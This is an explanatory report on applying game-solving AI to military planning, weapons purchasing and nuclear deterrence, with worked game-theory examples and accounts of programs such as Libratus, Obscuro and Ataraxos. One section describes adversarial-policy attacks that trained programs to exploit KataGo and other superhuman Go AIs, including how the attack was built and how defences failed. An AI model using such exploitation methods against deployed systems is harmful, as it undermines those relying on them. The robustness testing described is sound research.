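# Using game-solving AI to advise on nuclear deterrence and arms investment

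## Games, deterrence and the chain from model to advice

Game-solving AI is software that computes how to act against an opponent who hides information and may be bluffing. It grew out of game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Sandholm, in *Super-Human AI for Strategic Reasoning* (2017), reported that his program Libratus had beaten four top poker professionals. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) describes a large win by the program Ataraxos over the most decorated player in the history of Stratego, a board wargame with concealed pieces. Military planners also face opponents who conceal their forces and intentions, and Sandholm listed military applications among the possible uses of his methods. These results raise the question of whether a government should consult such a program on what to deter a rival with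 and which weapons to buy.

### A small game and its solution

A game, in the technical sense, is a formal model of a conflict. It specifies the players, their possible moves, what each knows when moving, and how much each outcome is worth to each player, expressed as a number called the payoff. Chess players can both see the whole board, but poker is an imperfect-information game, where a player must move without knowing something relevant, such as the other side's cards. In war, one side might not know the position of a submarine or an order that the enemy gave yesterday.

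In a simple example, a defender has two targets, worth 3 and 1, and can guard only one. An attacker can hit only one, and each side chooses without seeing the other's choice. The attacker gains the target's full worth if it is unguarded and nothing otherwise. The game is zero-sum, meaning one side's gain is always the other's loss.

| | Attacker hits the first target (worth 3) | Attacker hits the second target (worth 1) |
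|---|---|---|
| Defender guards the first target | 0 | 1 |
| Defender guards the second target | 3 | 0 |

If the guard always stands at the first target, an attacker who learns this will attack the second and gain 1. If the guard always stands at the second, the attacker can gain 3 by attacking the first. The defender can do better by choosing at random. Let p be the probability of guarding the first target. Attacking the first target then gains 3(1 − p) on average, and attacking the second gains p. The attacker will choose the attack with the larger average gain, so the defender wants to make that gain as small as possible. It is smallest when the two gains are equal, so 3(1 − p) = p, which gives p = 3/4. Either attack then gains 0.75 on average.

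The attacker can run the same calculation. If the attacker hits the first target with probability q, the expected gain is 1 − q when the defender guards that target and 3q when the defender guards the other. These are equal at q = 1/4, where the expected gain is again 0.75. The value of the game is therefore 0.75, because the defender can hold the expected loss to that amount and the attacker can guarantee an expected gain of the same amount.

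A mixed strategy chooses among moves at random with fixed probabilities, while a pure strategy always makes the same move. The two mixed strategies above form a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by being the only one to change strategy. If u₁ is the first player's expected payoff and stars mark the equilibrium strategies, then u₁(s₁\*, s₂\*) ≥ u₁(s₁, s₂\*) for every alternative strategy s₁, and likewise for the second player.

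J. D. Williams solved this game in *The Compleat Strategyst* (1954), a primer written at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force. He counted the value that survives, which is 3¼ of the original 4, and noted the odd result that the attacker should usually go for the less valuable target. In general, with targets worth a and b, the attacker hits the first with probability b/(a + b). Raising the first target's worth from 3 to 9 reduces how often the attacker goes there from one time in four to one in ten, because the defender now guards it nine times in ten.

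*Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (Wang, Beardsell and colleagues, 2026) explains that players mix moves at random to control how much information they leak. If a player's moves depend predictably on what that player holds, the opponent can infer the holdings from the moves. The paper also points out that a player who mixes two moves at equilibrium must expect the same payoff from both, since otherwise the player would gain by shifting towards the better one. Williams anticipated the complaint that leaving a grave decision to chance is irresponsible. He answered that the dice are "an instrument of your will and not your master", because the analyst has already done all the reasoning in formulating the problem, assessing the payoffs and computing the odds.

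Hiding a choice has a measurable value in this game. If the attacker could see which target was guarded before striking, the defender's best option would be to guard the first target and lose 1. The defender would lose nothing if it could see which target was about to be attacked.

A strategy's exploitability is how much more a best-responding opponent could gain against it than against equilibrium play. If a defender tosses a fair coin, an attacker can gain 1.5 on average by attacking the first target. That is 0.75 more than at equilibrium, so the coin toss has an exploitability of 0.75. Always guarding the first target has an exploitability of 0.25, and the 3/4 strategy has an exploitability of zero.

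Dalkey's *Games and Simulations* (1964), a RAND paper, recalled that such solutions had appealed to military analysts because an enemy who plays badly can only help you, and because you could announce your strategy in advance to an enemy as perceptive as yourself without losing anything. In the two-target game, the defender could publish the 3-to-1 odds and keep secret only where the guard stands today. But an enemy's mistakes may not help the defender at all. Against the 3/4 strategy, the attacker gains 0.75 from either target, whatever the reasons for choosing it. If there were a third target worth 0.5, which the defender never guards, an attacker who hit it would gain 0.5 instead of the available 0.75. A defender who knew that an attacker always went for the first target could guard it every time and lose nothing. But that requires an opponent model, an estimate of how a particular adversary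 will behave, and a defender who acts on a wrong one becomes exploitable in turn.

### Deterrence and the forces behind it

Deterrence means keeping a rival from acting by making its expected loss from acting exceed its expected gain. Suppose a rival would gain 10 from seizing a territory and lose 100 to retaliation. If it puts the chance of retaliation above one in ten, its expected loss exceeds its gain. All three numbers are the rival's estimates, which the deterring state can influence but cannot observe. In the Cold War, the threatened retaliation was nuclear. According to *Thinking About America's Defense* (Kent, 2008), by 1960 that threat had long been the centrepiece of American efforts to deter a Soviet attack.

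The threat of retaliation depends on the weapons that would survive an attack. A second-strike force consists of nuclear weapons that can survive an attack and retaliate, and the usual example is missile submarines, which are hard to find at sea. A first-strike incentive is the advantage a side sees in attacking first rather than waiting and perhaps being attacked. A rival gains little from a surprise attack if most of a state's weapons would survive it, but if most would be destroyed, the rival has a reason to strike early and the state has a reason to fire its weapons before losing them.

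Force structure is the number and kinds of weapons and units a state maintains. It changes slowly because a submarine or bomber takes years to build and then serves for decades. What a state buys now therefore helps determine what threats it can make later and how nervous its rivals will be.

### The chain from model to advice

Getting from a solver to a decision takes several steps, most of which are not computation. Analysts first specify the game. For the two-target problem, this meant valuing the targets at 3 and 1 and assuming that a guard always succeeds and that the attacker always attacks. A game about deterrence would also need to give the attacker the option of not attacking, and a payoff for it. For a realistic battle, the rules usually come from a simulator, software that computes what happens when given forces take given actions.

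The next step is to run a solver, a program that computes an exact or approximate equilibrium of the game it is given. A game with two targets can be solved with a line of algebra, but the version of poker that Sandholm's program Libratus played has 10¹⁶¹ decision points. Libratus first solved an abstraction, a smaller and simpler version of the game, and then recalculated parts of its plan in finer detail as each hand went on.

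The analysts use the solution to recommend a plan or a purchase. The plan is for the defender to guard the first target three times in four. To recommend a purchase, the analysts must change the forces, solve the game again and compare the values. A second guard would cut the expected loss from 0.75 to zero, while moving a third of the first target's worth out of the attacker's reach would cut it only to 0.67. On these numbers, the second guard reduces the expected loss nine times as much as the move, and a budget officer could weigh that against the two prices.

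Next the analysts have to compare the game with the real adversary, who may value different things, have moves the game leaves out, or follow habits that no equilibrium player would. A difference between the solved game and the real situation, whether in players, moves, information or payoffs, is a specification error. If the second target is actually worth 2, the solver's output will not reveal the mistake, and the 3/4 strategy will expose the defender to an expected loss of 1.5, where the right odds would have held it to 1.2.

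Finally, a commander issues orders, or a government signs a contract or states a policy. The rival may see this and respond, which would change the situation that the analysts modelled.

### Three uses of the same chain

Officials and researchers propose this kind of analysis for decisions that differ a great deal in ambition.

Tactical planning is the least demanding use of game-solving AI. A commander already has certain forces and wants a course of action (a candidate military plan) against an enemy whose aims are almost directly opposed. *Colonel Richard's Game* (Grometstein, 1989) gives a typical case in which one side fires missiles at a coastal base, the other defends it with radar-guided interceptors, and the attacker can use some of its missiles against the radar instead. The payoff can be counted. In May 2026 the US Department of Defense issued a call titled *Game-Theoretic AI for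 Robust Course of Action (COA) Generation and Wargaming*, asking companies for an engine that computes approximate Nash equilibria of large zero-sum games with imperfect information. The department wants the system to scale from individual air combat to operations with thousands of assets in the air, at sea and on land, according to the text on the contracting site G2Xchange.

Choosing a force structure is harder, because the payoff is performance in wars that have not happened, against a rival who is also arming. *A robust optimization approach for a two-player force-design game* (Christiansen, Ernst and Rieger) models this choice as an arms race in rounds. Both players acquire assets, and the model then tests the defence against a range of possible attacks. The planner prepares for the worst case and assumes nothing about the opponent's goals. In a sign of practical interest, US Air Force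 official Thomas Lawhead said in January 2026 that advanced wargaming would help the service define the attributes it needs to win (Heckmann 2026, *Air Force Leveraging AI for Advanced Wargaming*).

Nuclear deterrence policy is the most ambitious use. The desired outcome is that nothing happens, and the payoffs must express what a government would accept to avoid destruction, or risk to avoid defeat. Dalkey noted in 1964 that military games above the level of tactics and battles are generally not zero-sum, and that both sides can lose disastrously in a general nuclear war. People have nevertheless continued to propose game theory for decisions at this level. The research agency DARPA set up a programme, *Serial Interactions in Imperfect Information Games Applied to Complex Military Decision Making*, to explore strategic as well as tactical and operational applications. Coletta (2019), in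 *Game Theory Applications to 21st Century Deterrence*, argued at the US Air Force Academy that game theory can help people reason clearly about deterrence, a more modest proposal than using a solver to find the answer. His slides also list objections from critics in the policy community, including that the theory requires preference orderings and has trouble with many players, partial information and options that appear only during a crisis.

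### Solvers and language models

Much of the AI now entering defence work consists of language models, which are trained on text and answer in words. A language model can reason about a game, often well, but it does not compute an equilibrium. Wang and colleagues explain that a language model is trained to predict and reason in language, whereas a solver minimises exploitability. They tested eight language-model configurations on poker decisions for which a commercial solver had supplied the equilibrium probability of each move. The models' highest-probability move matched the solver's in 57.2% of cases. Giving the models short rules distilled from the solver's output raised this to 76.1% and roughly halved the average distance between their probabilities and the solver's.

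The strongest models do better than that on smaller games. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) generated new two-player betting games, solved 27 of them, and had ten language models play against the equilibrium strategy. The five frontier models broke even. One of them, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, chose a move that lost it nothing in 99.1% of its scored decisions.

A player who breaks even can still be exploited, as the two-target game shows. An attacker who always hits the second target also breaks even against the 3/4 strategy, gaining 0.75 on average, but a defender who notices the habit will move the guard there for good and concede nothing. Shadarevian and colleagues tested for such habits by asking each model the same question ten times at points where the equilibrium mixes. No model mixed as the equilibrium does, and GPT-6 Astra varied its answer at only 9% of these points.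 In their games the loss was small, about 0.02 chips a deal for GPT-6 Astra against an opponent who exploited the habit. The loss in bigger games is unknown because the hardest games in the set were too large to solve exactly on one machine.

*Failure to Mix* (2025) reports that the language models it tested could work out the correct mixed strategy by reasoning but then failed to choose actions with the right probabilities. A random-number generator would presumably fix this, but only once the model has the right probabilities, and a large game still requires a way to find them.

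Defence wargaming, in which people or programs make the decisions for each side of a simulated conflict, now has roles for both game-solving programs and language models. A diagram in the U.S. Air Force's *WarMatrix* briefing of August 2026 assigns game theory and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) to generating courses of action, and language models to research, planning and analysis. Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory planned a wargaming lab in which language models would play staff advisers and enemy leaders, as Army Times reported in *New lab offers generative AI for defense wargaming* (2025). At the US Army War College, according to its journal War Room (2026), faculty run student war plans through a language model to help judge the results. The model produces a written summary of operations and intelligence, which may be perceptive but can't include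 an exploitability figure, because nobody has solved a game.

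## How a solver finds an equilibrium

A line of algebra solves the two-target game because each side has only two moves. In larger games, solvers start with an arbitrary strategy for each side, play the two against each other, shift each towards whatever would have done better, and repeat. The methods differ in what they adjust and in how much can be proved about the resulting strategy.

### What a solution guarantees

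In a two-player zero-sum game worth v to one player, an equilibrium strategy earns that player at least v on average against any opponent, even one who has read the strategy in advance. A strategy with exploitability ε earns at least v − ε on average. The game may have several equilibria, but any equilibrium strategy of one player forms an equilibrium with any of the other's, so neither has to guess which equilibrium the other has chosen.

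The guarantee applies to the average payoff over the random choices, so a defender who follows the 3-to-1 odds can still lose the better target in a single attack. The guarantee also requires exactly two players with exactly opposed payoffs. With a third player, or an outcome that both sides want to avoid, an equilibrium strategy may earn far less than its equilibrium payoff if another player departs from the equilibrium.

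### Fictitious play and regret matching

One of the oldest methods is fictitious play, which George Brown devised at RAND around 1950. In each round, each player looks at how often the opponent has made each move so far and picks the best reply to that record. Suppose both sides of the two-target game begin at the first target and break ties in its favour. The guard stays there for five rounds while the attacker repeatedly hits the open second target. The guard then moves to the second target for three rounds, until the attacker switches to the first. The share of rounds the guard has spent at the first target falls from 1 to 0.63, climbs to 0.90 by round 29, drops to 0.68 by round 38, and keeps swinging around 3/4 by smaller and smaller amounts. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that in zero-sum games both players' records converge to equilibrium. The move in any single round is still a pure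 strategy, which an opponent could predict and exploit, so only the average is worth using.

Regret matching adjusts the probabilities more gradually. A player's regret for a move is the extra payoff the player would have had by making that move in every round so far, with the opponent's play unchanged. Writing σᵗ for the player's mixed strategy in round t and uₜ for the payoff against what the opponent did in that round, the regret for move a after T rounds is

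Rᵀ(a) = Σₜ [uₜ(a) − uₜ(σᵗ)]

and the probability of a in the next round is its share of the positive regrets:

σᵀ⁺¹(a) = max(Rᵀ(a), 0) / Σ_b max(Rᵀ(b), 0)

If no regret is positive, the player gives every move the same probability. The table shows the two-target game when both sides start by giving each target a probability of one half. Each pair of regrets lists the first target's regret, then the second's.

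| Round | Probability of guarding the first target | Probability of attacking the first target | Defender's regrets after the round | Attacker's regrets after the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.5, −0.5 | +0.5, −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | +0.5, −3.5 | +0.5, +0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | +0.5, −4.5 | 0, +1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | +0.5, −3.5 | −1, +1 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | +0.5, +0.5 | −5, +1 |

In round 1 the defender expects to lose 1. It would have expected to lose 0.5 by guarding the first target and 1.5 by guarding the second, so its regrets are +0.5 and −0.5. In round 2 both sides choose the first target, where the attacker gains nothing but would have gained 1 at the second. By round 4 the attacker has stopped attacking the first target. The defender loses for four more rounds before guarding the second target looks as good in hindsight, and in round 9 it tosses a coin again.

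Eight rounds are enough to show how regret limits the error. Over those rounds the attacker gains 6.5 in expectation. The attacker's largest regret is 1, so the best fixed target would have gained 7.5, or 0.9375 a round, and that is exactly what a best response gains against the defender's average strategy. The defender's largest regret is 0.5, so the best fixed post would have lost 6, or 0.75 a round, which is what the attacker's average strategy secures. Even an analyst who had never seen the algebra would now know that the value lies between 0.75 and 0.9375. In general, if R₁ and R₂ are the players' largest regrets after T rounds, the exploitabilities of their two average strategies satisfy

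ε₁ + ε₂ = (R₁ + R₂) / T

Here the right-hand side is 1.5/8, or 0.1875. All of it comes from the defender, whose average probability of guarding the first target is still 0.94. The attacker's average has already reached 1/4.

With regret matching, a player who has n moves and payoffs spanning a range Δ never accumulates more regret than Δ√(nT) over T rounds, whatever the opponent does. Average regret therefore shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T, and halving the bound takes four times as many rounds. A player would need 180,000 rounds to guarantee an average regret below 0.01 in the two-target game, though actual runs usually get there much sooner. An analyst can also compute the regrets as the program runs and stop when the error is small enough. Few other kinds of military advice come with a measured error, but this one measures only the distance from equilibrium in the game as written.

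### Counterfactual regret minimization

Most conflicts involve more than one move. Analysts represent them as a game tree, in which each node is a history of moves and each branch is a possible next move. Nodes that a player cannot tell apart form an information set, and the player must choose each move with the same probability at all of them. A player with two options at each of 100 information sets has 2¹⁰⁰ complete plans, which is too many to list. Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues published in 2007, avoids listing them by keeping a separate set of regrets at each information set.

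Suppose the attacker in the two-target game has a scout who spots the guard half the time. The attacker now has three information sets: the scout saw the guard at the first target, saw it at the second, or saw nothing. One round of CFR goes as follows.

1. The program works out what each move would earn at each information set, given both sides' current strategies.
2. It weights those earnings by the probability that chance and the opponent would bring play to that point if the player were trying to get there. This "if" is what makes the regret counterfactual.
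3. It adds the weighted regrets to the running totals, sets new probabilities by regret matching, and updates the average strategy.

If everyone starts with coin tosses, play reaches "guard seen at the second target" with probability 1/4. Hitting the first target then gains 3, while a coin toss gains 1.5, so the regret is 1/4 × 1.5 = 0.375. When the scout saw nothing, the guard may be at either target, each with weight 1/4. Hitting the first target has a weighted gain of 0.75 and the coin toss 0.5, so the regret is 0.25. From the next round on, the attacker strikes the open target whenever the scout reports. The defender now loses at least 1.5 by guarding the second target and at most 1 by guarding the first. Adding the scout therefore moves the guard from a 3-to-1 mixture to a permanent post at the first target, and raises the value of the game from 0.75 to 1.

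Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's regret over the whole game is no larger than the sum of the positive regrets at the information sets. Using regret matching to reduce the regret at each information set therefore reduces the total, and in a two-player zero-sum game the average strategies converge to equilibrium. The drawback is that the program has to hold the game tree in memory, or at least sample it repeatedly.

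### Growing a game from a few moves

Double oracle methods start with a small version of the game and add only moves that improve a player's result. Suppose the two-target game gains a third target worth 0.5, and the program starts with a version in which the defender can only guard the first target and the attacker can only attack it. The attacker's best reply in the full game is to attack the second target, so the program adds that move. The attacker now always chooses it, so the program adds the defender's best reply, which is to guard the second target. Solving the resulting two-by-two game gives the familiar odds and a value of 0.75.

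The program checks for best replies once more. The attacker would gain only 0.5 by attacking the additional target, and the defender would lose 1.5 by guarding it. Neither side can improve, which proves that the small game's equilibrium is also an equilibrium of the full game. The result would be the same with a thousand additional targets worth less than 0.75 each, as long as the program could search them for a best reply.

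In a complicated wargame, nobody can compute an exact best reply, so policy-space response oracles (PSRO) use machine learning to approximate one. The program trains a neural network, by trial and error, to beat the opponent's current mixture of strategies. It then plays the networks against one another in a simulator, enters the average results in a payoff table, solves the table for a new mixture, and trains another network against that mixture. The method is attractive for military problems because it needs only a simulator that can play the game out. But the stopping test becomes less reliable, because training can fail to find a better reply even when one exists.

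### Self-play

Self-play reinforcement learning does not need the growing collection of opponents. A neural network plays both sides and raises the probability of moves that led to wins. A naive version can cycle between strategies. In the two-target game, the guard chases the attacker from one target to the other, and neither settles on a mixture.

The usual remedy is regularisation, a penalty for straying too far from some reference strategy. At each decision the network maximises

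Σₐ π(a)q(a) − η·D(π, π_ref)

where q(a) is the estimated payoff of move a, D measures how far the strategy π is from the reference, and η sets the strength of the penalty. With a coin toss as the reference in the two-target game, η = 1 holds the attacker near it, hitting the first target 51% of the time. At η = 0.1 the figure is 28%, close to the true 25%. Training starts with a strong penalty and weakens it gradually. Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games*, note that theorems establish convergence to equilibrium for idealised versions of this procedure. A real run stops after a finite time and stores its strategy in a network that can only approximate it.

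Results have nonetheless been good enough to change practice. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) cites a benchmark study in which a well-tuned method of this kind matched or beat CFR and PSRO pipelines. The paper's own program, discussed below, uses a method no more elaborate than that one.

### Search at decision time

Most of the strongest programs also calculate during play, refining a precomputed strategy (the "blueprint") for the current position. This can go wrong when information is hidden. Suppose the attacker in the two-target game recalculates just before striking, assuming that the guard is at the first target with probability 3/4. Both targets then look equally good, so the calculation may produce a strategy of always hitting the first. That strategy is optimal if the assumption holds, but the defender could exploit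 it by guarding the first target more often, which would make the assumption false.

One solution lets the opponent, within the calculation, take a fixed payoff instead of playing on. This payoff equals the most it could have earned against the blueprint, so the new strategy must leave the opponent no better off than before. Kubicek and colleagues call such methods safe because an exact calculation never produces a strategy more exploitable than the blueprint. The new strategy may still be poor if the blueprint is poor, and safe methods require a lot of computation when many positions are consistent with the public information.

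Libratus, which beat four poker professionals in January 2017, combined most of these ideas. According to Sandholm, it computed its blueprint with a version of CFR that samples the tree, visiting moves with very negative regret less and less often. It then re-solved the rest of the hand after every opponent move, using safe methods. Another module looked for bet sizes opponents were using to exploit gaps in the abstraction and computed better replies to them. Libratus has only a partial guarantee. Its search preserves the quality of the blueprint, but the guarantee doesn't cover errors from the abstraction, because the blueprint solves a simplified game.

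Poker is a fairly small hidden-information game. A Texas hold'em player can have any of 1,326 hands, while *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* puts the number of possible piece configurations in Stratego at more than 10³³. To handle games as large as Stratego, recent programs have had to give up some of the theory.

### Obscuro, Ataraxos and Generals.io

In Fog of War chess, players see only the squares their own pieces can move to, and win by capturing the king. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) describes Obscuro, a program that plays the game entirely by searching. Obscuro tracks every position consistent with what it has observed, usually up to a million, and samples a few hundred of them. It builds a small game from the sample, computes an approximate equilibrium with a fast variant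 of CFR, extends the game tree along the moves those strategies lead to, and repeats until it runs out of time.

Obscuro scored 85.1% in 1,000 games against the previous best program and won 97 of 100 completed games against human players of varying strength. It then beat the top-ranked human 16 games to 4. Each side had three minutes per game plus two seconds per move. The match lasted two days, so the human could study the first ten games overnight. Two equal players would be unlikely to produce such a lopsided result (p = 0.0118). Obscuro ran on ordinary consumer hardware.

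Obscuro has a weaker guarantee than the theory behind it. Zhang and Sandholm prove that their method of growing the tree finds an exact equilibrium given unlimited time. In practice, Obscuro discards positions that can matter only through long chains of reasoning about what each player knows the other knows, and they acknowledge that this is not always sound. It also plays the latest strategy from its equilibrium calculation, although the convergence proof covers only the average strategy. Finally, it randomises among at most three moves and often settles on one. This restriction made it much stronger, and the full program scored 70.2% against a version that mixed freely, but winning matches and lowering exploitability can call for different choices.

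Ataraxos combines self-play and search. One network learns to arrange the 40 Stratego pieces, another learns to move them, and a third learns to predict the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, the program samples possible arrangements of the hidden pieces, simulates play from them with candidate moves, and shifts its move probabilities one step towards the moves that did best. These simulations treat every opponent as a copy of Ataraxos.

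In the main test, Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time Stratego world champion, and won 15, lost 1 and drew 4. Niemeijer could prepare between games and knew that the program would not adapt to him. He received $1,000 for taking part, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. Attendees at the 2025 world championship played another 40 games against Ataraxos and won 2. These results are convincing, and training cost only a few thousand dollars. The reinforcement-learning run took one week on 16 high-end graphics processors and used roughly 1/500th as much computation as DeepNash, DeepMind's earlier Stratego program.

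Zewe (2026), in *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego*, wrote for MIT's news office that the system could someday help people choose strategies in military manoeuvres. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* limits the claim to problems "for which fast, accurate simulators can be constructed". The speed requirement alone rules out many problems. Training used 208 billion simulated steps, and a combat simulator that took one second per step would need about 6,600 years to produce that many on a single machine.

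Generals.io, a real-time strategy game, is closer to a military campaign in form. Players raise armies, capture territory and search for the enemy's base, seeing only their own cells and the ones next to them. Straka and colleagues trained their program for seven days on four graphics processors, rewarding it only for winning. During two months on the public ranking ladder, it came first in all ten weekly standings and won 946 of 1,147 rated games. It beat the two strongest humans 189–67 and 32–18. Even a perfect equilibrium player loses some games when information is hidden, so the 67 losses don't by themselves show a flaw.

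Straka and colleagues checked their simulator's accuracy by replaying 10,000 ranked games in it. The simulator matched the real game's engine on every cell at every turn. A combat simulator can't be tested this way because no engine exists for a future war.

### Superhuman does not mean unexploitable

Physics Today's *AI researchers solve game theory behind Stratego* (2022) described DeepNash as playing tactical moves that an opponent can't exploit. Its evidence was DeepNash's win rate, 84% against expert humans and 97% against other programs. The evidence for Ataraxos and the Generals.io program is also their playing records. According to Kubicek and colleagues, a theorem limits how much Ataraxos's single-step search can raise exploitability. They prove a similar limit for longer searches, though it can be very loose. If the largest possible payoff is 1, the original exploitability is 0.01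 and η is 0.1, their formula still allows an exploitability of 0.64. Neither result limits how exploitable the trained network was before the search, and calculating that exactly is infeasible in games of this size.

A lower bound is easier to get. Researchers can train a second program solely to beat the one being tested, and a true best response would do at least as well. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) did this to KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. Go ought to be a favourable case, because both players see the whole board, the game is zero-sum, and KataGo was far better than any human.

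Their attacking program played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side's moves. It could query KataGo's network for its output on any position but could not inspect the network's internals. With less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, the attacker won more than 97% of games against it at superhuman settings. It still won 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. It won by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. If the players take each colour equally often, equilibrium play earns at least half the points, so a 97% loss rate implies an exploitability of at least 47 percentage points.

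The attacker otherwise played Go badly enough to lose to amateurs. Human experts learned the ring attack and used it to beat KataGo without a computer's help. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that the attack also works on several other superhuman programs, including Leela Zero and FineArt. Keeping a program secret may therefore protect it less than one would hope, because an attack developed on one system can work on others trained in similar ways.

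Attempts to repair the weakness have had limited success. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences by training new attackers against each repaired program.

KataGo's developer had already added ring positions to the training games. The updated program never lost to the original attacker. But the attacker was then retrained, using 8% as much computing power as the defence had taken, and won 92% of the time. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then loses a large group.

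Next, they alternated nine times between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The final version of KataGo beat all the earlier attackers. But a newly trained attacker, using less than 5% of KataGo's computing power, won 81% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move. This attack weakened as KataGo examined more positions, but another attacker, trained for longer, still won 42% of games at 65,536 positions per move.

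Their last defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, but ring attacks beat that too, which suggested that the training process was a likely cause. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a program may explore few unusual positions if it trains only against an opponent that matches its strength and reasoning. Ataraxos and the Generals.io program also learned by playing themselves. Their regularisation encourages more varied play, which might protect them, but a human playing 20 games, or even 256, is a much weaker test than an attacker trained for hundreds of processor-days.

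KataGo has kept improving, and its training site announced a very strong new network in April 2026. The site rates networks by their games against one another, so the ratings can't detect a weakness that all the networks share. They therefore don't show whether the 2026 versions would withstand a newly trained attacker. A defence ministry could commission a similar attack on any solver it intended to rely on. A successful attack would show how much a rival could gain by exploiting the solver, though the solver might still be unsafe if the attack failed.

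## From a solved game to a weapons budget

To compare purchases, analysts solve the game once for each force they might buy. Let V(f) be the defender's expected loss at equilibrium with force f. A purchase x that costs c is then worth

[V(f) − V(f + x)] / c

per unit of money, and the analysts rank the options by that figure.

### What a purchase is worth

Calculating the effect of a very small change doesn't require solving the game again. In a zero-sum game with a single equilibrium, a slight change in the payoff for one outcome changes the game's value by the size of that change times the outcome's probability. In the two-target game, the attacker hits the first target while it is unguarded one time in 16 and the second while it is unguarded nine times in 16. Moving a little property out of the second target therefore saves nine times as much as moving the same amount out of the first,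 even though the first is worth three times as much.

The shortcut is only approximate for larger purchases. It predicts that moving a full unit of worth out of reach will save 0.06 at the first target and 0.56 at the second, while the true savings are 0.08 and 0.75. Savings from separate purchases also can't simply be added together. A second guard saves 0.75, and so does emptying the second target, but buying both still saves only 0.75. Analysts therefore have to solve the game for whole packages of purchases, and 20 optional purchases make about a million packages.

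The solver's error also matters more here than in play. Eight rounds of regret matching put the value of the two-target game between 0.75 and 0.94, too wide a range to rank two options that differ by 0.08. Programs such as Ataraxos have no known upper limit on their exploitability, so one fleet might appear better than another only because the program had learned to play it better.

Ordinary cost-effectiveness analysis assumes a fixed threat, such as a particular attack plan, and looks for the purchase that does most against it per dollar. Solving the game again lets the attacker change the plan in response to the purchase. Suppose the defender halves the worth of the second target. A defender who adjusts can save 0.375 if the attacker keeps to the old odds, but only 0.32 if the attacker adjusts too. When the analyst starts from equilibrium and lets only the defender adapt, any error overstates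 the saving, because an attacker who can change plans does at least as well as one who can't.

### Colonel Blotto and the rival's budget

The basic model for spreading forces over many objectives is the Colonel Blotto game, which the mathematician Émile Borel described in 1921. Two commanders divide their forces among the objectives without seeing each other's allocation, and whoever sends more to an objective takes it. Both have to randomise, because an opponent who knew the allocation in advance could abandon the most heavily held objectives and send slightly more forces to the rest.

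Brian Roberson solved the version with equally valuable objectives in 2006. Suppose there are ten objectives, and a state with 80 units faces a rival with 100. At equilibrium, the rival sends each objective between 0 and 20 units, with every amount equally likely and the total always 100. The state leaves each objective empty with probability 0.2 and otherwise sends an amount drawn from the same range. It wins four objectives on average. If the forces are not too unequal, a weaker side with A units against B wins an average share A/(2B) of the objectives.

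Buying ten more units would win the state 0.5 more objectives on average, but only if the rival buys none. The rival can restore the old ratio by buying 12.5 units. The table shows how many objectives the state expects to win in each case.

| | Rival buys nothing | Rival buys 12.5 units |
|---|---|---|
| State buys nothing | 4.00 | 3.56 |
| State buys 10 units | 4.50 | 4.00 |

This is an outer game in which the moves are purchases and the payoffs come from solving the inner game of allocation. Suppose a unit costs either side 0.03 of the value of an objective. The state then pays 0.3 and the rival pays 0.375, each to gain at least 0.44. Each should buy regardless of what the other does, so both buy and end up with the same split as before and less money.

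The outer game is not zero-sum because both sides lose what they spend. A zero-sum solver can still find its equilibrium if the analyst credits each side with the other's costs, which makes the payoffs sum to zero without changing either side's best purchase. The solver will correctly find that both sides buy in equilibrium. Both would be better off if neither bought, but the solver won't return that outcome because it isn't an equilibrium.

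### Missile defence as three moves

In missile defence, the defender usually moves twice. It buys and places interceptors, the attacker studies the layout and chooses targets, and the defender then assigns interceptors to the missiles in flight. Operations researchers call this a defender-attacker-defender model:

min_x max_y min_z L(x, y, z)

Here x is the layout, y the attack, z the assignment of interceptors and L the damage. Nobody needs to randomise, because each side sees the previous move before making its own.

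Suppose the two targets worth 3 and 1 face two missiles, and the defender has two interceptors that never miss. If an interceptor can protect only the target beside it, the best visible layout puts both at the first target, and the attacker destroys the second, for a loss of 1. Concealing the layout lowers the expected loss only to 0.92. In equilibrium, the defender puts both interceptors at the first target with probability 9/13, one at each with probability 3/13 and both at the second with probability 1/13. If the interceptors have enough range to cover both targets, the defender can wait to see where the missiles are going, so the loss falls to zero. That reduction is 13 times as large as the one from concealment.

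With a third missile, the attacker can fire all three at the first target, and one will get through even the long-range defence, for a loss of 3. A third interceptor brings the loss back to zero. The defence is therefore a good investment only if the defender can add interceptors about as cheaply as the attacker can add missiles. American analysts made this comparison for damage-limiting forces in 1964, and it recurred throughout the later debate on missile defence.

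In 2005, Gerald Brown and colleagues at the US Naval Postgraduate School published a related model for positioning missile-defence platforms. They put a figure on the value of secrecy by comparing attackers who knew the layout with attackers who did not. In 2021, Andrew Keith and Darryl Ahner applied counterfactual regret minimization, a game-solving method, to a game of allocating air and cyber defences together under imperfect information. Double oracle methods also suit this problem, because ten batteries and 30 possible sites already allow 30 million layouts.

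### Buying for a whole campaign

Real commanders need supply lines, unlike commanders in a Blotto game, who can send forces anywhere. Winning one real battle also changes the odds in the next. *Dynamic Operational Planning in Warfare* (McCarthy, Dahan and White, 2024) builds both features into a zero-sum campaign game and uses it to value an investment.

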